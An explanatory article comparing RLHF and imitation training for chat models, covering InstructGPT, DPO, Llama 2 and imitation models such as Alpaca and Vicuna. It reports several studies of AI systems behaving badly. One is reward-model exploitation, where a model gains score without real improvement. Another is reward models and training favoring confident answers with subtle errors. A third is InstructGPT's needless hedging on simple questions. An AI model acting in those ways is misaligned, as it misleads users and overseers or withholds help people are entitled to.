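# Reinforcement learning from human feedback versus imitation data in training chat models

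## What are RLHF and imitation training?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and imitation training are two ways to turn a language model that can only continue text into an assistant that answers questions. In RLHF, people compare answers the model has written, and training makes the model more likely to write the kind they preferred. In imitation training, the model learns to reproduce example answers written by people or by another, usually stronger, model. Developers of leading chat models have normally trained them on example answers first and then used RLHF. Since 2023, researchers have argued over whether imitation training alone is enough and how much of the best commercial models' lead comes from RLHF.

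### From text prediction to an assistant

A large language model is a neural network that takes a sequence of tokens, each a word or part of a word, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. During pre-training, the model makes these predictions over a huge collection of text, and an algorithm adjusts its parameters (the learned numbers, or weights) to reduce the errors (Türkoğlu, 2026, *Large Language Models*). To generate text, software picks a token according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the sequence and repeats.

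The probability of a whole answer is therefore a product. For a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ of $T$ tokens,

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \pi_\theta(y_1 \mid x)\cdot \pi_\theta(y_2 \mid x, y_1)\cdots \pi_\theta(y_T \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{T-1}),$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the model with parameters $\theta$ and each factor is the probability of one token, given the prompt and the tokens before it. The letter $\pi$ comes from reinforcement learning, where a rule for choosing actions is a "policy". Here the actions are tokens.

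Pre-training produces a base model, which has learned a great deal from its text but doesn't consistently answer questions. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the example of the prompt "What is the capital of France?", which a base model might continue by asking for the capitals of Germany and Italy, since it was trained only to continue patterns in text. Post-training is all the later training that turns a base model into a usable assistant.

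### The InstructGPT recipe

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) is the source of the standard account of RLHF for chat models. It describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT from GPT-3, a base model whose largest version has 175 billion parameters. Only about 40 contractors, whom OpenAI chose with a screening test, wrote the example answers and made the comparisons. OpenAI later trained ChatGPT with the same methods but collected the data slightly differently.

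The recipe opens with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which means training a model to reproduce example answers token by token. Contractors wrote answers for about 13,000 prompts, some of which they had made up themselves and some of which came from OpenAI's customers. Training then minimised the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\,\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big].$$

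The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the example answer, averaged over the dataset $D$. If an answer has three tokens and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, the answer has probability 0.36 and the loss is 1.02. Raising all three probabilities to 0.9 reduces the loss to 0.32. Pre-training uses the same loss, but in imitation training, as Lambert explains, developers usually mask out the prompt so that the model learns to write answers and not users' questions.

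A model with a lower loss does not always give better answers. Ouyang and colleagues found that the loss on held-out examples began to rise after one pass through the training examples, but further passes still improved the ratings that people gave to the model's answers. They therefore trained their SFT models for 16 passes.

The next step is to train the reward model, a second network that takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a numerical score. It learns from preference data, records of which answer a judge preferred. For each of about 33,000 prompts, the contractors ranked four to nine answers, most of them written by SFT models. Each ranking gave between six pairwise comparisons (for four answers) and 36 (for nine). Ouyang and colleagues built the reward model from a language model with 6 billion parameters by replacing the layer that outputs token probabilities with one that outputs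 a score.

To get from choices to scores they relied on a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It gives the probability that a judge prefers answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$ as

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

where $r$ is the score, or reward. The function $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Suppose the reward model gives one answer 1.2 and another 0.2. The difference is 1, and $\sigma(1)$ is 0.73, so the model predicts a 73% chance that a judge prefers the first answer. Scores of 101.2 and 100.2 would imply the same 73%, because only the difference counts.

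Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimising $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ for each pair, where $y_w$ is the winner and $y_l$ the loser. In the example, the loss is 0.31 if the judge picked the first answer and 1.31 if the judge picked the second. A probabilistic formula suits this data because the contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time (the match with the worked example is a coincidence). The reward model learns the preferences of those contractors, who were following OpenAI's written instructions. Ouyang and colleagues state explicitly that these preferences are not a general measure of human values.

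The last step is the reinforcement learning itself, which needs prompts but no human answers or labels. The SFT model writes an answer to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) changes the parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The updated model then writes new answers. InstructGPT's training used about 31,000 prompts and went through 256,000 answers in batches of 512, so each prompt appeared about eight times.

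Left to itself, this process would push the model towards whatever the reward model happens to overrate. The objective therefore contains a penalty for drifting from the starting point:

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

The objective favors a model whose answers score well on average and that stays close to a frozen copy of the starting model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the trained model, $\pi_\theta$, has moved from that copy. It is the average of the log-ratio $\log\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ over answers that the trained model writes. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they diverge. The weight $\beta$ sets the penalty per unit of divergence.

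If the answer with a reward of 1.2 has a log-ratio of 3, training has made it about 20 times as probable as it was under the starting model. With $\beta = 0.1$, the penalty is 0.3, which reduces the reward to 0.9. Ouyang and colleagues used a much lower weight, 0.02, which would reduce the reward only to 1.14. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) explains that, in practice, software applies the penalty to each token of the answers that the model samples, and the log-ratios of the tokens add up to the log-ratio of the whole answer.

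The penalty is needed because the reward model was trained only on answers like those the starting model writes, and its scores become unreliable for answers that are very different. Without the penalty, the model may also collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. Even with it, InstructGPT's scores fell on some standard language tests, and Ouyang and colleagues recovered most of the loss by mixing ordinary pre-training updates into this last step.

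Labelers preferred the finished model to GPT-3 by a wide margin, and the additional training required little computation. For the largest version, SFT took 4.9 petaflop/s-days (a unit of total computation) and reinforcement learning took 60, compared with 3,640 for pre-training GPT-3. These figures don't include the contractors' work.

### Direct preference optimization

Reinforcement learning is the awkward part of the recipe. It involves several models at once, one of which has to keep writing fresh answers, and the training is often unstable. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to do without it. Their method, DPO, starts from the fact that the RLHF objective has an exact solution:

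$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big).$$

The best model's probability for each answer is proportional to the starting model's probability multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward. $Z(x)$ rescales the results so that they sum to one. For example, with $\beta = 0.1$ and rewards of 1.2 and 0.2, the odds of the first answer against the second rise by a factor of $e^{10}$, or about 22,000.

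This formula is of little direct use, because computing $Z(x)$ means summing over every possible answer. Rafailov and colleagues turned it around and solved for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The troublesome term now depends on the prompt alone. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the term cancels. What remains is a loss that contains no reward model. With $h_\theta(y)$ standing for the log-ratio of an answer, $\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$, it reads

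$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[h_\theta(y_w) - h_\theta(y_l)]\big)\Big].$$

The language model's own probabilities determine each response's score. At the start, the model is identical to the reference model, so both log-ratios are zero and the implied chance that a judge prefers the winner is 50%. If training raises the log-probability of the winner by 3 and lowers that of the loser by 2, then with $\beta = 0.1$ the implied chance is $\sigma(0.5)$, or 62%. The model trains on a stored set of pairs, much as in SFT, and generates no responses during training.

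DPO and RLHF with PPO thus aim at the same optimum, but they may not produce the same model from the same data. The term "RLHF" nonetheless now covers both. For instance, in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) use DPO in experiments that they describe as reinforcement learning from AI feedback, where a model makes the preference judgments instead of a person. A result about "RLHF" may therefore come from a method with no reinforcement learning loop.

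### On-policy and off-policy training

*Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sorts training methods by the source of the text that the model learns from. On-policy training uses answers that the current version of the model writes. Off-policy training uses text from a person, another model, or an earlier version of the same model. SFT on a stored dataset is off-policy, and the last step of the InstructGPT recipe is on-policy.

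DPO in its usual form counts as off-policy, though the case is less clear-cut. The stored pairs often come from the SFT model that DPO starts from, so at the first update they are the model's own answers. Each later update changes the model but not the pairs. *TMS* (2026) describes the same mismatch in SFT, where the target answers also stay fixed.

The origin of the training text limits what a method can teach. Zhao and colleagues point out that off-policy examples can show a model behaviour it would not reliably produce by itself, whereas on-policy training works on the situations the model actually gets into. Two newer methods are also on-policy. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the result is checked by a program or against a known answer. In on-policy distillation, a student model writes the answers and a teacher model grades every token.

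### Copying people and copying models

The SFT loss is calculated the same way whether a contractor or a stronger model wrote the target answer, but the practical differences are large. Human answers cost money and take time to write, and their quality depends on the writers. A model can produce hundreds of thousands of answers, at its own level of quality and with its own mannerisms and mistakes. Answers from another model that are used as SFT examples are called imitation data.

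Learning from imitation data is a form of distillation, which means training a student model on the outputs or probabilities of a teacher model. The information available for training the student depends on whether the teacher is open or closed. An open model, or open-weight model, is one whose developer has released the weights so that others can run, study and modify it (*Beyond the Binary*, 2026). A closed model is available only through its developer's service. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) explains that users of such a service can send any prompt but cannot see the training data, architecture or next-token probabilities. The student can therefore be trained only on the text of the teacher's answers.

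Models range from fully open to fully closed. The OECD notes in *Balancing innovation transparency and risk in open weight models* that developers can release or withhold code, data and weights separately, and can attach restrictive licences to what they release. Many open models come without their training data, so outsiders can download a model without knowing whose answers it was trained on.

### What "RLHF beats imitation" can mean

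People use this phrase for at least three different comparisons, and evidence for one of them says little about the others.

One way to compare the methods is to train two copies of the same base model, one on example answers only and the other with RLHF as well. This is the cleanest test of RLHF, but because RLHF normally starts from an SFT model, it measures what RLHF adds to imitation. The RLHF copy has also usually been trained with more human labels and more computation. In the InstructGPT recipe, it had rankings for 33,000 prompts in addition to the written answers.

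A different comparison sets a weak student model against a strong teacher. Gudibande and colleagues trained base models with between 1.5 and 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's answers, then compared them with ChatGPT. They describe a closed assistant as a proprietary base model plus proprietary fine-tuning data, and the student shares neither. If the student falls short, its weaker base model could be the whole explanation. ChatGPT had also been trained with RLHF, so its answers pass on some of the effects of RLHF to any model that imitates them. A student's failure to match ChatGPT is therefore poor evidence about what RLHF would have done for the same student.

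The remaining comparison is between using a strong model as a teacher, which writes answers for the student to copy, and using it as a critic, which chooses between answers for preference training. Sharma and colleagues set up this test with GPT-4 and with Claude. The result is meaningful only if the same model fills both roles. In the open datasets of the time, GPT-3.5 had often written the answers while the stronger GPT-4 supplied the judgments, so any gain from the feedback stage could have come from the better model instead of the better method. Because no person gives feedback in this comparison, it cannot settle whether human feedback is worth its cost.

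The claim that closed models lead because of RLHF goes further than any of these. Two rival products can differ at once in their base models, the quantity and quality of their post-training data, their computing budgets and their use of reinforcement learning, so a difference in their scores does not show which factor is responsible.

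## How much does RLHF add to a model trained only on example answers?

In the experiments that compare the two most directly, people preferred the answers of models trained with RLHF to those of models trained only on example answers (supervised fine-tuning, or SFT). The margin was often wide. OpenAI's InstructGPT, for example, beat its SFT baseline in about 73% of comparisons. RLHF raised accuracy on some tests and lowered it on others. The RLHF models were also trained on much more human data, which may account for part of their lead.

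### Early tests on summaries

OpenAI combined SFT with reinforcement learning for summarization before it did so for general instructions. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) compared three ways of training a model to summarize news articles and Reddit posts: SFT on reference summaries, reinforcement learning from human judgments, and SFT followed by reinforcement learning. The combination did best. Reinforcement learning alone did worse than SFT on ROUGE, which measures how much a summary's wording overlaps with that of a reference summary. ROUGE arguably favors imitation, because the SFT model had learned to reproduce reference summaries and the model trained only with reinforcement learning had never used them.

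In 2020, OpenAI researchers used human judgments of quality to train models to summarize Reddit posts. People preferred these models' summaries to both the human-written references and the summaries from much larger models trained only with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The models' summaries of news articles were nearly as good as the human-written references, without any further training on news. People also preferred summaries from models trained against a learned reward model to those from models trained against ROUGE.

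### InstructGPT against its SFT baseline

Ouyang and colleagues extended the test to the much wider range of requests from OpenAI's customers. They trained SFT and RLHF versions of GPT-3 at three sizes (1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters) and tested them on prompts from customers whose data they had kept out of training. They measured how often labelers preferred each model's answer to that of the largest SFT model.

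Labelers ranked plain GPT-3 lowest, followed by GPT-3 with worked examples in its prompt, GPT-3 with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and the models further trained by reinforcement learning with PPO. They preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the SFT baseline in 73.4% of comparisons (±2 points). They preferred it to plain GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons and to GPT-3 with worked examples in 71%.

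In the experiment's best-known result, labelers preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the untuned 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. For these customers' prompts, post-training mattered more than size. But the smaller model had gone through both SFT and RLHF, so this result doesn't show how much either stage contributed.

The 73% figure compares the RLHF model with an SFT model other than the one it started from. For the baseline, Ouyang and colleagues picked the SFT model that the reward model scored highest. Reinforcement learning started from one trained on the examples for two passes instead of 16, with some pre-training text mixed in. They found that the final results were not very sensitive to this starting point, so the mismatch probably matters little.

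### Tests from other starting points

Anthropic ran a similar project at about the same time but without SFT on human answers. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) started from "context-distilled" models of up to 52 billion parameters. Context distillation trains a model to answer as it would if its prompt began with sample conversations featuring a good assistant. They note that this is much more like prompting than like SFT, so their results show what RLHF adds to a well-prompted model.

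Crowdworkers chatted with two models at once. At each turn they saw one response from each and picked the better one. The researchers converted the win rates into Elo scores, a rating system from chess in which only the difference between two scores matters. If one model leads another by $\Delta$ points, its expected win rate is

$$P = \frac{1}{1+10^{-\Delta/400}}.$$

A lead of 100 Elo points means a 64% win rate. Elo uses the Bradley–Terry formula on a different scale, so a difference of 1 in reward equals about 174 Elo points.

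The crowdworkers clearly preferred the RLHF models to the context-distilled ones. Anthropic's follow-up paper, *Constitutional AI* (2022), dropped context distillation from its RLHF models because reinforcement learning improved them much more. It applied RLHF directly to base models, which means an imitation stage is useful but not necessary.

A third project, *Safe RLHF* (2023), measured what RLHF adds to imitation of another model's answers. It started from Alpaca-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on answers written by an OpenAI model. Three rounds of training, using one model to score helpfulness and another to score harm, produced Beaver-v3.

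| Gain of Beaver-v3 over Alpaca-7B | Elo points | Implied win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness, human judges | 364 | 89% |
| Helpfulness, GPT-4 as judge | 245 | 80% |
| Harmlessness, human judges | 238 | 80% |
| Harmlessness, GPT-4 as judge | 268 | 82% |

These gains are larger than InstructGPT's lead over its SFT baseline, which works out to about 176 points. The larger gains don't make the method better, since Alpaca-7B started out much weaker and the judges and prompts were different. But a model trained on imitation data could evidently still gain a lot from preference training.

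### Llama 2 and the case for comparing over writing

Meta described the RLHF process for its open model Llama 2-Chat in unusual detail. According to *Llama 2* (2023), many people on the project at first preferred supervised fine-tuning, and reinforcement learning seemed to them "a somewhat shadowy field", but they changed their minds during the work.

Meta began with public instruction data, then replaced millions of third-party examples with a smaller, cleaner set from its contractors, which notably improved the results. It stopped collecting at 27,540 examples. When the team checked 180 of them by hand, the SFT model's answers were often as good as the human ones. Meta therefore moved its annotation effort to comparisons and collected more than 1.4 million, about 51 for every written example.

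Annotators wrote a prompt, saw two answers from different versions of the model, and chose the better one. They also recorded how much better it was. Meta collected new comparisons every week and used them to train five successive RLHF versions of the model.

Until the fourth version, Meta used only rejection sampling. In this method, the model writes several answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the model then trains on the best one much as it would in SFT. Later training added PPO. Much of what Meta called RLHF was therefore imitation of the model's own best answers. It differed from ordinary SFT mainly in where the examples came from and how Meta selected them. Meta sampled answers only from its largest model, with 70 billion parameters, and trained the smaller models on the answers it selected. The smaller models' results therefore mix the effects of RLHF with those of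 copying a stronger model.

*Llama 2* gives two reasons why comparing answers worked better than writing more examples. The first is that annotators write unevenly, and SFT teaches the model to imitate their careless answers as well as their good ones. If one example in ten is careless, a model that fits the examples perfectly will be careless about one time in ten. A reward model only has to learn that careless answers usually lose comparisons, and reinforcement learning then makes them rare. Low-scoring answers gradually disappeared from Llama 2-Chat's output as RLHF progressed, although the reward model itself supplied the scores.

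The other reason is that people can judge work they could not produce. SFT limits the model to roughly what the best annotators can write, but someone who can't write a good poem may still recognize the better of two. Bai and colleagues found some support for this when they hired professional writers to write ideal answers. Crowdworkers preferred the main RLHF model's answers to the writers' answers 56% of the time, and preferred those of a version trained only for helpfulness 51% of the time. Bai and colleagues warned against reading much into this, because many of the writers' prompts were "softball questions".

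People compare answers less consistently than this argument might suggest. Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers agreed on only about 63% of comparisons. On new helpfulness data, Meta's helpfulness reward model matched annotators' choices 81% of the time when the annotators had called one answer significantly better, but only 55% of the time when they had called the difference negligible or were unsure. A single comparison is weak evidence, which is one reason Meta needed so many.

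### The RLHF models had more human data

An obvious objection to these results is the RLHF models' extra human data. For InstructGPT, the imbalance involves the type of prompt as well as the amount of data:

| Training prompts for InstructGPT | Written by contractors | From customers |
|---|---|---|
| SFT (example answers) | 11,295 | 1,430 |
| Reward model (rankings) | 6,623 | 26,584 |
| Reinforcement learning (no labels) | 0 | 31,144 |

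The test prompts came from customers, as did all of the prompts for reinforcement learning and 80% of the reward model's, but only 11% of the SFT prompts. The example answers were also short, averaging 38 tokens for the contractors' own prompts and 88 for customers' prompts. Some of InstructGPT's lead over the SFT baseline may therefore reflect practice on the kind of request used in the test, which SFT could also have provided if contractors had written more answers to customers' prompts.

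More examples would not necessarily have closed the gap. Ouyang and colleagues also trained the largest GPT-3 separately on FLAN and T0, two public collections of standard language tasks with instructions attached, using about a million examples from each. Both models did worse than the SFT baseline, which was trained on 13,000 examples. In head-to-head comparisons, InstructGPT beat the FLAN model 78% of the time and the T0 model 79% of the time. Classification and question answering made up much of the public data but only about 18% of what customers asked for. Both here and in Meta's experience with third-party data, the fit and quality of the examples mattered more than their number.

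Models seem to learn more from comparisons between good answers than from comparisons between mediocre ones. Bai and colleagues trained two models on about 44,000 comparisons each. The first model's comparisons all came from conversations with an early context-distilled model. For the second, a third came from that early model, a third from an improved system that picked the best of several answers, and a third from recent RLHF models. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second model. Collecting comparisons between good answers requires a model that already writes good answers.

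None of these projects ran a fair test of the two methods, which would give one group of contractors a fixed number of hours to write answers and another group the same hours to compare them. Meta's check of 180 examples suggests that more written answers would have helped little, because the SFT model's answers were already often as good as those people wrote. The existing experiments can still help a developer who has an SFT model decide what to buy next, because they show that comparisons and RLHF reliably improve on it.

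### Scoring a preference-trained model by preferences

Another objection is that the scoring is circular. RLHF trains a model to give answers that raters prefer, so a high win rate with raters may show only that the training worked as intended.

Ouyang and colleagues reduced this problem in two ways. They hired a second group of labelers who had produced no training data and had not taken the screening test, and this group preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate. The model had therefore not just learned the tastes of the labelers who trained it, though both groups came from the same suppliers. They also changed the labelers' priorities, from helpfulness to the user during training to truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation.

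A related risk is that the model learns to exploit quirks in the reward model's scoring that don't match people's preferences. Bai and colleagues tested for this by splitting their comparisons in half and training a reward model on each half. They then trained a language model against one reward model and scored it with both. The scores agreed until about 150,000 training samples. After that, the reward model used in training gave higher scores than the other, so some of the measured gain was not real improvement.

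Llama 2-Chat's measured lead over ChatGPT varied with the judge. Meta's reward models rated it above ChatGPT on helpfulness and safety after the third RLHF version. Meta acknowledged that these models might favor Llama 2-Chat, so it also used GPT-4 as a judge. The lead was then smaller, though the latest version still had a win rate above 60%. Human raters found the two almost level. On about 4,000 prompts with three raters each, the 70-billion-parameter model won 36% of the time, tied 31.5% and lost 32.5%. The prompt sets differed, so the figures are not strictly comparable, and the human test included no coding or reasoning prompts.

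Preference can still measure what users like, which a company selling a chat assistant has good reason to care about, but it is not a measure of knowledge or accuracy. Preference and knowledge can also diverge without RLHF. Türkoğlu cites an experiment in which training on selected conversations raised a model's GPT-4-rated conversation scores but barely changed its score on a multiple-choice knowledge test.

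### Effects on benchmarks

Tests with fixed answers avoid the circularity, and RLHF has a less consistent record on them. The scores below are for the 175-billion-parameter models in the InstructGPT experiment, without worked examples in the prompt. The last column is for the version OpenAI called InstructGPT, which mixed pre-training updates into reinforcement learning.

| Test | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO | PPO with pre-training updates |
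|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (questions about a passage) | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| DROP (reasoning over a passage) | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| French-to-English translation | 38.9 | 36.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) | 78.1 | 75.3 | 74.3 | 80.7 |
| RTE (judging whether one statement follows from another) | 56.3 | 57.0 | 70.4 | 66.8 |

Researchers call such losses an "alignment tax". The table shows that RLHF causes only part of it. On DROP, the SFT model had already lost most of what the PPO model lost. On SQuADv2 and translation, PPO reduced scores far more than SFT did, and the pre-training updates recovered most of the loss. Ouyang and colleagues also tried strengthening the KL penalty, but even raising it to 100 times its normal value did not recover the losses in tests on the smallest model.

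Some of the lost ability returned when the prompt contained worked examples. In that setting, the SFT model scored 35.9 on DROP, slightly above GPT-3's 35.3. The model with pre-training updates reached 33.3, but plain PPO reached only 27.8. Part of the apparent loss may therefore come from how the model responds to an unfamiliar test format.

Bai and colleagues found that RLHF lowered the average score of their small models. Except on a trivia test, it improved the scores of their larger models, with 13 and 52 billion parameters, on tests without worked examples and left them about the same on tests with them. They note that their comparisons came from conversations with 52-billion-parameter models, which may have put the small models at a disadvantage. Their starting models and tests also differed from OpenAI's, so the two sets of results don't contradict each other.

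Meta noticed that the third RLHF version of Llama 2-Chat was worse than earlier versions at writing rhyming poems. At that stage, each version trained only on answers from the one before it. Meta addressed the problem by adding the best answers from all previous versions to the training data.

### Convincing answers and correct answers

Truthfulness is harder to measure than reading comprehension. TruthfulQA is a set of 817 questions, many of which invite a common misconception. In the InstructGPT experiment, an automatic grader counted 27% of the largest SFT model's answers as both true and informative, compared with 75% for PPO and 69% for PPO with pre-training updates. The automatic grader overstated the improvement, as two of the test's creators pointed out to Ouyang and colleagues. Human graders found only a small, though statistically significant, improvement over GPT-3. The gap in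 automatic scores also shrank, to 26% for SFT and 38% for PPO, when the instructions told the models to say "I have no comment" unless they were certain.

Raters can only penalize the errors they notice. Anthropic told its crowdworkers that "lying isn't helpful" but did not expect them to check many facts, and they often preferred answers containing web links that didn't work. A reward model trained on such choices will score answers higher for including links, whether or not the links work.

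Bai and colleagues found the same weakness when they tested their reward models on examples written by people. The models chose the better answer 86% of the time, but their confident mistakes favored polished, misleading answers over honest admissions of ignorance. In the worst case, a user asked how US presidential elections work. In one answer, the writer admitted to not knowing and suggested a web search. The other answer was fluent and detailed but wrongly put the total number of electors at 270 (there are 538). The reward model scored the wrong answer much higher. These models had trained only on machine-written answers, which may explain why they misjudged human-written ones so badly.

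Reinforcement learning makes this weakness more serious. If subtle errors don't lower an answer's score and a confident tone raises it, training favors confident answers with subtle errors. Bai and colleagues drew this conclusion and advised against relying on human feedback to make models honest. Win rates can't reveal the problem, because the people who judge the answers miss the same errors.

The evidence that RLHF made these early models less accurate overall is weak. On tasks where the answer should use only information in the prompt, InstructGPT invented facts 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Anthropic's larger models also improved on TruthfulQA after RLHF. However, these comparisons are with untuned or lightly tuned models, so they are limited evidence of what RLHF did beyond SFT.

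Raters' preferences can also make answers too cautious. InstructGPT sometimes hedged on simple questions. When asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, it answered that nobody could accurately predict the result. Ouyang and colleagues suspect this happened partly because they had told raters to reward humility and the reward model learned to do the same.

Developers of open models have since added a training stage that doesn't depend on human approval. *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) describes the recipe for Tülu 3, released in November 2024, as supervised fine-tuning (SFT), then direct preference optimization (DPO), then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Olmo 3, released in December 2025, follows the same order. In RLVR, answers are checked, and a wrong answer that fails the check gets no reward, however convincing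 it is. Comparing the SFT version with the finished model therefore measures the combined effect of preference training and verifiable rewards. Isolating the effect of preference training requires also testing the model after the DPO stage.

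## Can a weaker model become as good by copying a stronger model's answers?

The evidence so far suggests that a weaker model generally can't become as good as a stronger one by copying its answers. A small model can cheaply pick up the stronger model's tone and format and learn to follow instructions, and it can come close to the stronger model's accuracy on a narrow task. But when researchers trained small open models on ChatGPT's answers in 2023, the resulting models still had less factual knowledge than ChatGPT and made more mistakes. Raters often missed the difference because both people and AI judges tend to favor long, confident answers.

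### The imitation models of early 2023

Several of these projects built on *Self-Instruct* (Wang, Kordi and colleagues, 2022), a method for generating training data. The researchers wrote 175 example tasks and prompted GPT-3 with a few at a time to produce more. GPT-3 also wrote the answers, and software discarded near-duplicates and malformed examples, leaving about 52,000 instructions with 82,000 worked examples. One of the researchers checked 200 and found only 54% valid in every respect. Training GPT-3 on the data still raised its score on 119 unfamiliar language tasks from 6.8 to 39.9, almost matching the 40.8 of an early InstructGPT model.

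In this experiment, GPT-3 learned from its own output, not a stronger model's. Before the training it mostly produced irrelevant or repetitive text and failed to stop at the right point, so it probably learned to answer more than it gained new knowledge. The InstructGPT model it nearly matched had been trained with SFT on human examples, without PPO, so the result is weak evidence about RLHF. Only at the end did the researchers try copying a stronger model, using a newer InstructGPT model to rewrite the answers. GPT-3 did 10% better in human ratings after training on the rewritten set.

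Academic groups then gained stronger base models to train when Meta released LLaMA. Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) generated 52,000 examples with OpenAI's text-davinci-003 and trained the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on them to produce Alpaca. Five of the project's students compared Alpaca's answers with text-davinci-003's without knowing which was which, and Alpaca won 90 comparisons and lost 89.

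LMSYS, a group of researchers at several universities, trained *Vicuna* (2023) on about 70,000 conversations from ShareGPT, a website where people posted their exchanges with ChatGPT. GPT-4 scored each model's answers to 80 questions, giving each answer up to 10 points, and Vicuna's total was 638 to ChatGPT's 693. LMSYS described this result as "90%* ChatGPT Quality" in the announcement's title, with a footnote calling the evaluation "fun and non-scientific". The percentage makes Vicuna look closer to ChatGPT than it was, because GPT-4 gave even weak answers high scores. In another comparison, it gave 513 of the 800 possible points to LLaMA without any assistant training.

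About 100 paid raters compared answers from *Koala* (Geng, Gudibande and colleagues, 2023) and ChatGPT to 180 queries that real users had posted online. Koala won or tied in over half of the cases. A version trained only on ChatGPT data did slightly better than one that also had twice as much data from other sources, though the difference may not have been significant. Geng and colleagues also noticed that Koala made false statements very confidently, and suggested that small models might acquire a larger model's confident style before its accuracy.

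| Model | Base model | Source of the copied answers | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | LLaMA 7B | text-davinci-003 | Under $500 for data, under $100 for training |
| Vicuna | LLaMA 13B | ChatGPT conversations from ShareGPT | About $300 for training |
| Koala | LLaMA 13B | ChatGPT conversations, plus public datasets | Under $100 for training |

These costs cover only the last step of training. Alpaca's took 24 GPU-hours, while LMSYS put the pre-training of the same base model at 82,000. The ChatGPT conversations used to train Vicuna and Koala were also free, because users had already shared them.

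### Broad and task-specific imitation

*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, published by Gudibande and colleagues in May 2023, tested the optimistic reading of earlier results, that open models would soon match closed ones by copying them. Seven of its eight authors had worked on Koala.

"The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs" distinguishes broad imitation, which tries to copy everything a model does, from task-specific imitation, which copies it on one kind of problem. For broad imitation, the researchers collected about 50,000 ShareGPT dialogues, 27,000 ChatGPT answers from a public research dataset and 10,000 exchanges from Discord servers. They trained GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and LLaMA (7 and 13 billion) on portions of this collection ranging from 0.3 million to 150 million tokens. For task-specific imitation, they started with ten factual questions with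 short answers and prompted ChatGPT to write 6,000 more in the same style.

In the human evaluation, 71 crowdworkers compared the imitation models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts. Three people rated each pair, and the majority decided. They judged about 70% of the best imitation model's answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better. The test left out coding prompts because crowdworkers could not judge them reliably, although coding made up 16% of a sample of the ShareGPT queries.

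Ratings stopped improving after a modest amount of imitation data. Gudibande and colleagues found that broad imitation brought no improvement over the base model on tests of general knowledge (MMLU, a multiple-choice test), programming (HumanEval) or factual recall (Natural Questions), and more imitation data sometimes lowered the score. The scores on Natural Questions were as follows.

| Training after pre-training | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
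|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| Broad imitation of ChatGPT | 10 | 15 |
| Imitation on similar factual questions | 22 | 27 |

ChatGPT scored 31, which was 11 points higher than the larger LLaMA model. Task-specific imitation narrowed that gap by 7 points with only 6,000 short examples, while broad imitation widened it by 5.

Some of this difference may come from format. The test counts an answer as correct only if it matches the reference exactly. The 6,000 examples taught the model to answer in a few words, while the ShareGPT data taught it to write conversationally. Gudibande and colleagues attribute the lower scores to a mismatch between the chat data and the benchmarks. So the drop from 20 to 15 may not mean the model forgot a quarter of the facts it knew, and the rise to 27 may not mean it learned many new ones.

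Larger base models did better on the benchmarks and in the ratings, while more imitation data made little difference to either. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that the imitation models were limited mainly by their base models. They argued that a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA would need a much more varied imitation dataset, closer in size to its pre-training data, to match ChatGPT broadly. LLaMA had been pre-trained on about a trillion tokens, more than 6,000 times as many as their largest imitation dataset contained.

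### Why the raters were impressed

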